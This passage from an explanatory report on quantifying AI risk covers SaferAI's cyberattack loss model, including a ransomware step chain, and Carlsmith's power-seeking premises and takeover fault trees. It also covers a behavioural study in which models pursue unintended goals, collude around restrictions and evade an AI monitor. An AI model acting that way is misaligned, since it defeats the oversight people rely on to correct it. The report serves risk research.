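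Level 5 requires a probability for every curve in the family, and an analyst may have no good basis for choosing those probabilities. Aven and Zio (2010) list several alternatives that require less information, including probability bounds and imprecise probability, in which a range replaces a single degree of belief. The simplest is an interval. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure with an average strength of 50 that carries an average load of 20. Given the usual variation in both, it fails with a probability of 0.27%. If the average strength could be anything from 45 to 55, that probability could be anything from 0.06% to 1%, with the highest value about 18 times the lowest.

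A probability box applies the same idea to a whole curve. Suppose experts agree that the frequency of some AI catastrophe is between 0.001 and 0.02 a year but refuse to say which values in that range are more believable. The chance that it has happened by a given year then lies between two curves:

| Years from now | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 63% |

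The box is the area between the curves. Both curves rise over time because an event has longer to happen by chance, and the gap between them shows the experts' ignorance. No one has to invent probabilities for the values in between.

This restraint has drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that a probability box contains no information about what lies between its edges and has no built-in way to be updated with new data. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the higher frequencies in a box from 0.001 to 0.02 look less believable, but the box stays the same because every frequency in it is still possible. The edges may also be no easier to justify than the distribution they replace, since experts who can't say whether 0.005 is more likely than 0.015 may not have good grounds for ruling out 0.03.

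A decision maker may not know what to do with a box either. If a government would ban a technology with more than a 20% chance of catastrophe in 50 years, it can't decide whether to act from the range of 5% to 63% alone. It needs a further rule, such as always using the upper bound, but it will then ban many safe technologies. Probabilistic methods are still the most common in the literature that Kutej and Rass reviewed.

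### Whether one probability is enough

Bayesians reply that a decision needs only one probability for each outcome. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Averaging over the possible frequencies gives that probability. Suppose an accident with either machine would cost $100 million, and a safeguard that prevents accidents costs $500,000 a year. At an average frequency of 0.01 a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, so both owners should buy the safeguard, whether the 0.01 comes from chance or ignorance.

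Some decision theorists disagree, and think it can be rational to avoid ignorance for its own sake. Someone who does so might pay more to get rid of the new machine for a single year than the old one, even if both have the same chance of an accident that year.

Even on the Bayesian view, the single probability has to be for the right event. An owner planning for 50 years needs the probability over that whole period, and can't tell from the annual average alone whether it is 39% or 10%. The calculation therefore has to keep chance and ignorance separate until the end, even if the decision maker never sees them separated. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues match Kaplan and Garrick's probability of frequency to a Bayesian theory of choice that makes this distinction.

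Separating chance from ignorance also matters when one option is to find out more. If an inspection could reveal whether the new machine has the flaw, its owner would have a 90% chance of being able to stop paying for the safeguard, so the inspection is worth up to $450,000 for each year the machine will run. An inspection is worth nothing to the old machine's owner, who faces the same annual risk.

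## Where do frequencies for AI misuse scenarios come from?

AI-assisted attacks have no operating record like the ones kept for pumps, so an analyst has to estimate an attack's frequency by combining estimates for its parts, as Rasmussen's team did for a core melt. SaferAI did this for the nine cyberattack scenarios it published in December 2025, which seem to be the most developed set of quantified AI scenarios. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compared two leading methods, SaferAI's and the one in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a proposal for setting limits on cyber risk.

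### Four factors and a baseline

SaferAI splits the loss from each scenario into four factors:

average yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The product of the first three is the frequency in the triplet, and the fourth is the consequence. A member of the project, replying to readers of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, argued that asking experts to estimate the total directly would hide what they disagree about.

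Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They publish their full working for one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company by about ten skilled criminals.

**Attackers.** The team assumed that 700 "affiliates", people or groups who carry out attacks with ransomware made by others, were active worldwide, and that about 200 of these were groups of the right kind. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, 40% of the groups left both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups left after that get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from one to 40.

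The team estimated how many attacks a group attempts each year in three ways. It got 150 from the hours a group can work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay together, and settled on 200. The 350 estimate is shaky because it depends on what "affiliate" means. Several of the records count three to six victims a year per affiliate, which the team read as three or four per person, or about 35 victims for a group of ten. Elsewhere in the model, an affiliate is the whole group. On that reading, the same records would give about 35 attempts a year instead of 350.

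**Success.** An attack has to get through nine steps that can fail:

| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
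| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%.

Recovery costs the victim of a successful attack about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The total damage is roughly $0.8 million.

Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, would carry out an average of 128 successful attacks a year. At $0.8 million per successful attack, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

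Because the factors are multiplied, small increases in several of them can greatly increase the yearly loss. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to 220, the chance of success to 8% and the damage per success to $0.9 million. No factor has risen by more than 25%, but the yearly loss has almost doubled, to $190 million.

### From benchmark scores to attack rates

SaferAI wanted estimates that would also apply to future AI systems, so it tied each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is built from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate a factor's value assuming that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably do and that attackers had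 full access to the system.

In the elicitation, experts first made their own estimates, then discussed them in an online workshop and revised them in private, and the team combined the results. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. There were ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so an expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

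At the workshop, experts gave reasons that a number alone would not have shown. Some thought AI would hardly increase the number of attackers, because the main barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware operation. One such operation, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code instead of joining an operation.

This took so much work that the human experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

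The team fits a curve to every estimate. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, it uses a related curve called PERT, defined by a minimum *a*, a maximum *b* and a most likely value *m*. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the minimum is 1, the most likely value 10 and the maximum 40, the mean is 13.5. The long upper tail pulls it above the most likely value.

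The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, whereas mixing experts would tend to offset them with other experts' lower estimates.

### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI of late 2025, which could do about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The second was an AI system that saturates both benchmarks, meaning it can do even the hardest tasks the team selected. These are the simulated experts' results for the small-company ransomware scenario:

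| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million happens to be close to the baseline's $102 million, but the two aren't comparable. The baseline figure is the product of the most likely values of each factor, while $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. These methods can give very different results. With 2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, but the simulated distribution for that chance peaks at 1.6%.

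The better comparison is between simulated means, which is the measure behind the uplift in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attackers | Attack | Effect of 2025 AI on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One amateur | Phishing, then altering a real invoice | Rises most |
| One to three criminals | Using bought passwords to steal data for extortion | Rises |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords by phishing and selling them | Rises |
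| Group of about ten | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rises |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware, small company | Rises |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware, large company | Falls |
| State hackers | Cutting power from a regional utility | Rises |
| State hackers | Cutting power from a large utility | Rises |
| Top state hackers | Stealing weapons designs | Falls |

Access to AI is unlikely to make top state hackers less dangerous, since they could choose not to use it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall occurs because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the mean. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, and a simulated expert answers 8 to 15 with a most likely value of 11. The most likely value rises,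 but the mean falls from 13.5 to 11.2. Such ranges may also have made some of the seven rises too small.

No single factor explained the rises across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The team also checked how much the distribution of losses would change if it knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so more research on any one of them would still leave a wide range. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the 95th percentile for the chance of success is 34 times the 5th. The ratio is 16 for the number of attackers, 8 for attempts per attacker, and 7 for recovery costs.

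### An uncertain average

With 2025 AI, the average yearly loss could be anywhere between $9 million and $1.7 billion. This range does not show how much losses would vary between good and bad years, because the simulation has only one loop, which draws values for unknown quantities, and no inner loop to simulate chance.

This omission matters little for common attacks, because uncertainty about the average is far more important than chance variation from year to year. If the true average is 128 successful attacks a year and they succeed independently, the count would fall between about 106 and 150 in most years.

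An attack that costs $10 billion once in a hundred years also averages $100 million a year, but almost every year would pass with no loss. Murray and colleagues accept that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, and recommend modelling them separately. As it stands, the method can't produce the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer, because it asked a small group of experts for the probability of a loss above a fixed size. When the experts assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available, their median probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

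### Testing the inputs

**Links between steps.** Multiplying nine probabilities is correct if each is the chance of success *given* that the earlier steps worked. SaferAI asked for estimates in this form, but they are hard to give. Suppose half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half are novices who succeed 50% of the time. Someone who estimates each step for an average attacker would say 70%, and 0.7⁹ is 4%. The true success rate is the average of 0.9⁹ and 0.5⁹, which is 19%, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly experts.

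The model also does not directly link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are either 5 or 20 groups and the chance of success is either 2% or 10%, with each value equally likely. If each group makes one attempt and the two factors are independent, the expected number of successes is 0.75. If the high values always occur together, it is 1.05, or 40% more.

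Two other simplifying assumptions in the models push the estimates up. One is that attackers can get around every safeguard on an AI system, and the other is that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

**Benchmarks.** To place a real AI system on the difficulty scale, the team has to treat it as if it solved tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so the team credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones.

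Some factors also have little connection to the benchmark the team chose for them. The team tied the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench because it contains cryptography puzzles, but several experts doubted that skill at hacking puzzles indicated anything about negotiating.

AI has also advanced quickly since the team ran its simulations in October 2025. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

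According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, many of the benchmarks first used to compare those two models were close to saturated, so their scores could hide Mythos Preview's large lead in exploiting software flaws. SaferAI's saturated level, which was hypothetical in 2025, is therefore probably the better guide to AI in late 2026. It may even be too low, because the scale ends there and any stronger system gets the same estimate. The project member on LessWrong called the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation of the current approach" and said the team was adding other indicators, such as tests on simulated computer networks.

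In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the gap in the final result was much bigger, and in some cases the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios come entirely from simulated experts, so they may be considerably lower than human experts' estimates would have been.

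The simulated experts sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI system that could do harder tasks, even though the question stated that it could also do all the easier ones. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The five simulated experts share one model's knowledge and mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that they gave similar answers whichever of the two benchmarks they were shown, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers were correct.

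The human answers had flaws too. One expert overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task. Nine volunteers are also too few to show what cybersecurity experts in general believe.

The results are hard to check because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and companies often hide successful ones. SaferAI made one rough comparison with outside data. In its ransomware baseline, ten groups with a hundred members in total collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. The team estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide carry out such attacks. At the same rate per person, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, an analytics company, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

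That match is reassuring about income per criminal, but it can't be used to check the number of groups. If the model had twenty groups instead of ten, they would collect twice as much and make up twice the share of the 3,000, so the estimated total would still be $600 million. Ransoms are also only a fifth of the damage in the model.

In another test, the team altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. So a reviewer can catch some bad numbers, at least in a field with as much published data as cybersecurity. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions of AI's effect before other researchers run experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

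### A baseline that keeps moving

Most of the baseline data came from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI, when the numbers were already changing fast. Murray and colleagues cite a count of active ransomware groups that rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from an attack, across companies of all sizes, rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to $2.83 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. Criminals also change their methods. The group Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting data but increasingly just steals it, so fewer of its attacks fit SaferAI's ransomware scenarios.

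SaferAI took the $650,000 recovery cost in its small-company baseline from the 2025 survey. If that cost went back up in proportion to the 2024 average, it would be about $1.2 million, and the baseline loss would rise from $102 million to about $175 million a year with the same number of attacks.

The number of attempts could change even faster. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a shift, in less than a year, from AI that assists individual attackers to AI agents that carry out multi-stage attacks faster than any human team could. SaferAI's simulated experts never made attempts per attacker the main reason for a rise, because they predicted that the risk of getting caught and the need for human oversight would limit attackers. If agents can work with little oversight, the need for it limits attackers less than they predicted.

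With 2025 AI, the top of the model's range for the ransomware scenario is about 200 times the bottom, so even an eightfold rise in losses could stay within that range and wouldn't refute the model. A baseline without AI will also get harder to measure, because once most attackers use AI, analysts will have to estimate what those attackers would have done without it.

### Biological attacks

SaferAI intends its method for biological misuse too, and the arithmetic would be the same, but experts would have less evidence to use. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of known software flaws, whereas *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that there is no comparable record of biological attacks. Experts have to reason almost entirely about events that have never happened, so their estimates rest mostly on judgement. The paper therefore recommends panels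 that include people who know biological weapons and people who work on defences against them, with training in how to express uncertainty.

The lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline frequency, but not on the frequency once AI can give attackers skills they used to lack.

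## Can loss of control over AI be given a frequency?

Analysts can estimate the frequency of misuse catastrophes by starting with the frequency without AI and multiplying it by the uplift AI provides. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so its baseline is zero and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. There are also no recorded catastrophes of this kind to count. There may be only one trial, since people who permanently lost power to AI systems could not start again, and a frequency would then describe only imagined repetitions.

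Most researchers have therefore estimated the probability of losing control by some date. Some combine estimates for the individual steps that would lead there, and others ask forecasters for the overall probability.

### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

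In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
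| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The two columns differ most on the fifth premise. Carlsmith noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of the end of human control. But he thought a world that had already let things go so wrong would be in serious trouble.

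Whether the sixth premise holds depends partly on values. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, and people who agree that humans would lose power can disagree about how bad that would be. In a triplet, this is a judgement about the consequence. Without the sixth premise, Carlsmith's numbers give a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power, and the superforecasters' numbers give 0.5%.

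Carlsmith described his estimate as unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. After five years of rapid progress in AI, a reader today might put the first premise close to 100%, but that alone would raise the product only to about 8%.

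Twelve reviewers of his report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half gave 2% or less. The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest, whereas the least certain failure rates in WASH-1400 were uncertain by a factor of about 1,000. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

An analyst can rewrite Carlsmith's numbers in Kaplan and Garrick's format, as a probability distribution over a frequency. Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 21%. If all three are true, the next two give a 26% chance that humanity permanently loses power. If any is false, the chance of losing power this way is close to zero. The analyst could then report a 21% probability that the frequency is 26% per trial and a 79% probability that it is close to zero. The average, 5.4%, matches neither case, and reporting it alone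 would hide the value of research into the third premise, which could show which case we are in.

### Trees and maps without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a narrower scenario. In it, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

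- Self-improvement can produce an AI system of this kind.
- Someone builds a system that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further branches divide some of these conditions into causes, and many include an "other" entry for unlisted causes. These entries work like small residual categories, but only within the chosen scenario. If many AI systems gradually took over without any of them improving itself, the catastrophe would fall outside the tree, though Carlsmith's premises cover that case.

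In two places Barrett and Baum could not decide between an AND gate and an OR gate, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". One joins safety measures built in before launch with measures taken while the system is improving itself. If either set of measures is enough to keep the system's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both sets fail, which is an AND gate. If both sets are necessary, one failure is enough, which is an OR gate. Suppose each set has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 4% with the AND gate and 36% with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version, and equal weights would give a 20% chance of unsafe goals. They put no probabilities in the tree because they thought that rigorous numbers would take much more research.

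*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the disagreements behind such estimates. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and covers questions such as how suddenly AI will improve and whether safety research will help. An arrow between two questions means the answer to one changes the probability of the other. For example, whether advanced AI systems pursue goals affects whether they would try to improve themselves, which in turn affects how fast their abilities grow. One question can affect several others, so the map can represent shared causes that a simple chain of premises leaves to the forecaster's judgement. The first version of the project's software can accept probabilities, but the team left collecting them from experts for a later stage.

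A tree or map can show where a safeguard might act, as when Barrett and Baum marked the points where review boards or confinement could break the chain. Without numbers, though, it can't show which safeguard would reduce the risk most. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly criticizes descriptive work on AI catastrophes as hard to use for ranking safeguards or setting risk limits.

### Do long chains make the risk look small?

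Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the highest of the twelve totals, suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonable give each step a probability of around 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's answer falls between these figures.

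Multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe gives too low a result if people don't adjust the later probabilities for the earlier steps having happened, as with the steps of a ransomware attack. For example, if one step happens, governments and companies are probably bad at handling AI, which makes the next step more likely.

Some of the reviewers' answers fit this pattern. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Part of that gap may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. This can't explain the gap for Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, whose six estimates multiply to 44% although he put the total at 65%. Soares himself got 69% from six steps and 77% from three. Multiplying gave lower answers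 in these cases, but that doesn't show which answers are closer to the truth.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do depend on several things all happening. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities, and the result should be tiny. Merging the steps would only hide how much the prediction requires. If one cause drives several steps, he would make that cause a separate premise.

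Links between steps can also lower the risk. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into stopping the most dangerous projects, which would make the fifth premise less likely once the fourth had come true. Carlsmith thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would provoke a huge response. Soares doubted that such a warning would come, because the AI system would have to be powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to take over.

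A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. Carlsmith accepted that this makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for the missing routes. Soares expected them to add more.

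Soares also pointed out that the choice of which outcome to break into steps can determine the answer. His example was an argument that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take safety seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three. If humanity were certain to survive when all three held and had a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival would be about 61%.

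Listing many routes can have the opposite effect and make the risk look too large. Suppose an analyst lists ten ways an AI system could take control and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% if the routes are independent, but only 5% if they all depend on the same rare failure and would succeed or fail together. People also tend to give each item on a list a noticeable probability, as in the fault tree experiment where splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important.

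The usual defence of listing routes is that leaving out real ones makes the total too low. An analyst can reduce double counting by estimating each route only for cases where the earlier ones have failed, and by putting any shared condition in a separate step. Carlsmith avoided double counting by discussing eleven factors that could help an AI system gain power, including hacking, money and persuasion, without adding up a probability for each. He gave a single probability, 40%, that an attempt to gain power would grow, by any route, until humanity lost power.

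### Forecasts of the whole outcome

Forecasters can avoid both problems by estimating the total directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of such estimates. One comes from the institute's panel of experts, who answered in May and June 2026. The other comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched in September. AIRO takes the median of four leading AI models' forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The experts answered a similar question.

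The yearly rates below assume a steady risk within each period:

| By the end of | Experts | AIRO | Experts' yearly rate since the previous row | AIRO's yearly rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The experts' rates look like frequencies of one catastrophe in 1,200 to 1,600 years, but they mix chance with ignorance.

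Individual researchers have given much higher numbers. The institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His estimate covers a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

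The next table compares these estimates with the experts' and AIRO's for the same date. Where neither gave a figure, it uses the steady rates above. It treats "the next few decades" as 2050.

| Who | Event | By | Estimate | Experts, 10% killed | AIRO, 10% killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | 2036 | Over 10% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Amodei | Everyone dies | 2050 | 25% | 2% | 6% |
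| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Over 10% | 3% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Same as Carlsmith | 2070 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

Extinction would also count as killing 10% of people, so Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates for the experts' event must be at least as high as the ones shown, and therefore at least twelve times as high as the experts'. Carlsmith's event is harder to compare, because only his definition covers a permanent loss of human power without mass deaths, and only the institute's covers an AI-caused disaster that killed a billion people but from which the survivors recovered.

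Comparing estimates for different dates can also exaggerate disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from an earlier project at the institute, found that sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed less about longer periods. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when the danger would arise.

One reason to take the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, and nobody has scored a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. According to AIRO, they search the web before answering, so they may partly repeat published human estimates.

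Even an accurate total can't show which scenario carries the risk. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both gave 2%, for nearly opposite reasons:

| | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible by 2070 | 10% | 90% |
| They cause over $1 trillion of damage, given the earlier premises | 95% | 10% |
| Humanity loses power, given those premises and the damage | 75% | 90% |
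| **Existential catastrophe** | **2%** | **2%** |

If someone built such systems next year, Wallace's answers would imply about a 17% chance that humanity loses power, and the engineer's would imply about 4%. A government that knew only the 2% figure could not tell whether to watch for these systems or work to prevent the first big failure.

The institute's totals are even less specific, because they can include AI-assisted pandemics as well as loss of control. AIRO has separate forecasts for biological, cyber and misalignment incidents, but these cover the combined harm from many incidents, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. They are not parts of the catastrophe total, so nobody can use them to divide it up.

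### Scores from contained tests

Another approach is to measure how AI systems behave. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 AI models on three factors: whether they pursue goals people didn't intend, whether they have the skills to do serious harm, and whether they can evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because loss of control would need all three factors.

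The team then ran each model through 400 simulated cases that covered dangers such as hidden goals and AI systems working together to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful goal and escaped detection by another AI model acting as a monitor. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. Skill alone did not explain the results. For example, GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their abilities were similar.

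This is useful evidence that short, simple tests can predict the results of longer and more complicated ones. A correlation of 0.84 means that the scores account for about 70% of the variation in average failure rates. For individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. The sample of thirteen models is also small, and five of them belong to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen.

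A failure rate in these tests is not the frequency of a catastrophe. That frequency depends on three quantities:

catastrophes per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the AI system fails in one × chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe

The tests are evidence only about how often a model fails in a dangerous situation, and that evidence is imperfect because Huang and colleagues designed the situations themselves and some models can recognise a test. Suppose a model fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If it meets ten of them a year and one failure in a million becomes a catastrophe, the frequency of catastrophe is one in a million per year. If it meets 10,000 a year and one failure in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, the frequency is one in ten per year. The test result would be the same in both cases, although the second frequency is 100,000 times the first.

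## What happens to the numbers when attackers adapt?

An attacker who sees that one target has become harder to hit may choose another, whereas a pipe in a reactor doesn't become more likely to break because engineers have strengthened a different pipe. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), multiplying an event's probability by the harm it would do may be acceptable in engineering, but when an intelligent adversary is watching, the probability depends on what the defender does.

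Suppose a criminal group attempts one cyberattack a year, and any success does $100 million of damage. Its chance of success is 0.5 against a bank, 0.4 against a hospital and 0.3 against a water company. Groups like this have aimed 60% of their past attacks at the bank, 30% at the hospital and 10% at the water company. In millions of dollars, the expected yearly loss is:

100 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 45

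The bank then improves its security, which cuts the chance that an attack there succeeds to 0.1. If the analyst keeps the same shares of attacks, the expected loss falls to $21 million.

If the group always attacks wherever it is most likely to succeed, the expected loss starts at $50 million a year, all of it at the bank. After the bank improves its security, the group switches to the hospital, and the expected loss is still $40 million. The improvement therefore saves only $10 million a year, compared with $24 million if the shares are fixed.

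The assumption also affects where a government should spend its money. The bank's improvement took 0.4 off one chance of success. If the same money could take 0.4 off the three chances in any combination, the government could instead bring all of them down to about 0.267:

| Defence | Expected loss, fixed shares | Expected loss, group picks the best target |
|---|---|---|
| No new security | $45 million | $50 million |
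| All of it at the bank | $21 million | $40 million |
| Spread until the chances are equal | $27 million | $27 million |

Protecting only the bank looks best if the shares are fixed, but spreading the money is much better against a group that switches. Spreading it might even prevent the attack, if the group would rather give up than accept a chance below 0.3.

Few real attackers are this flexible. A group that knows banking software may need months to learn how hospitals run their networks, and some attackers care about only one target. For many attackers, the loss probably lies between the two columns, and the analyst has to estimate where.

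### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem for a decade after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Paté-Cornell and Guikema's *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* proposed a model for ranking threats and countermeasures, because people had suggested so many possible attacks that, without numbers, it was hard to judge what any countermeasure would achieve. Kaplan's *Applying the General Theory of Quantitative Risk Assessment (QRA) to Terrorism Risk* (2003) argued that the theory he and Garrick had developed "applies perfectly well" to terrorism. The analyst would ask what an attacker could make go wrong and pay more attention to the attacker's resources. In 2004, Garrick and colleagues argued for using scenario-based assessment to decide which defences to pay for. A government has to divide its budget, and explicit scenarios and numbers at least let other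 people check its reasons.

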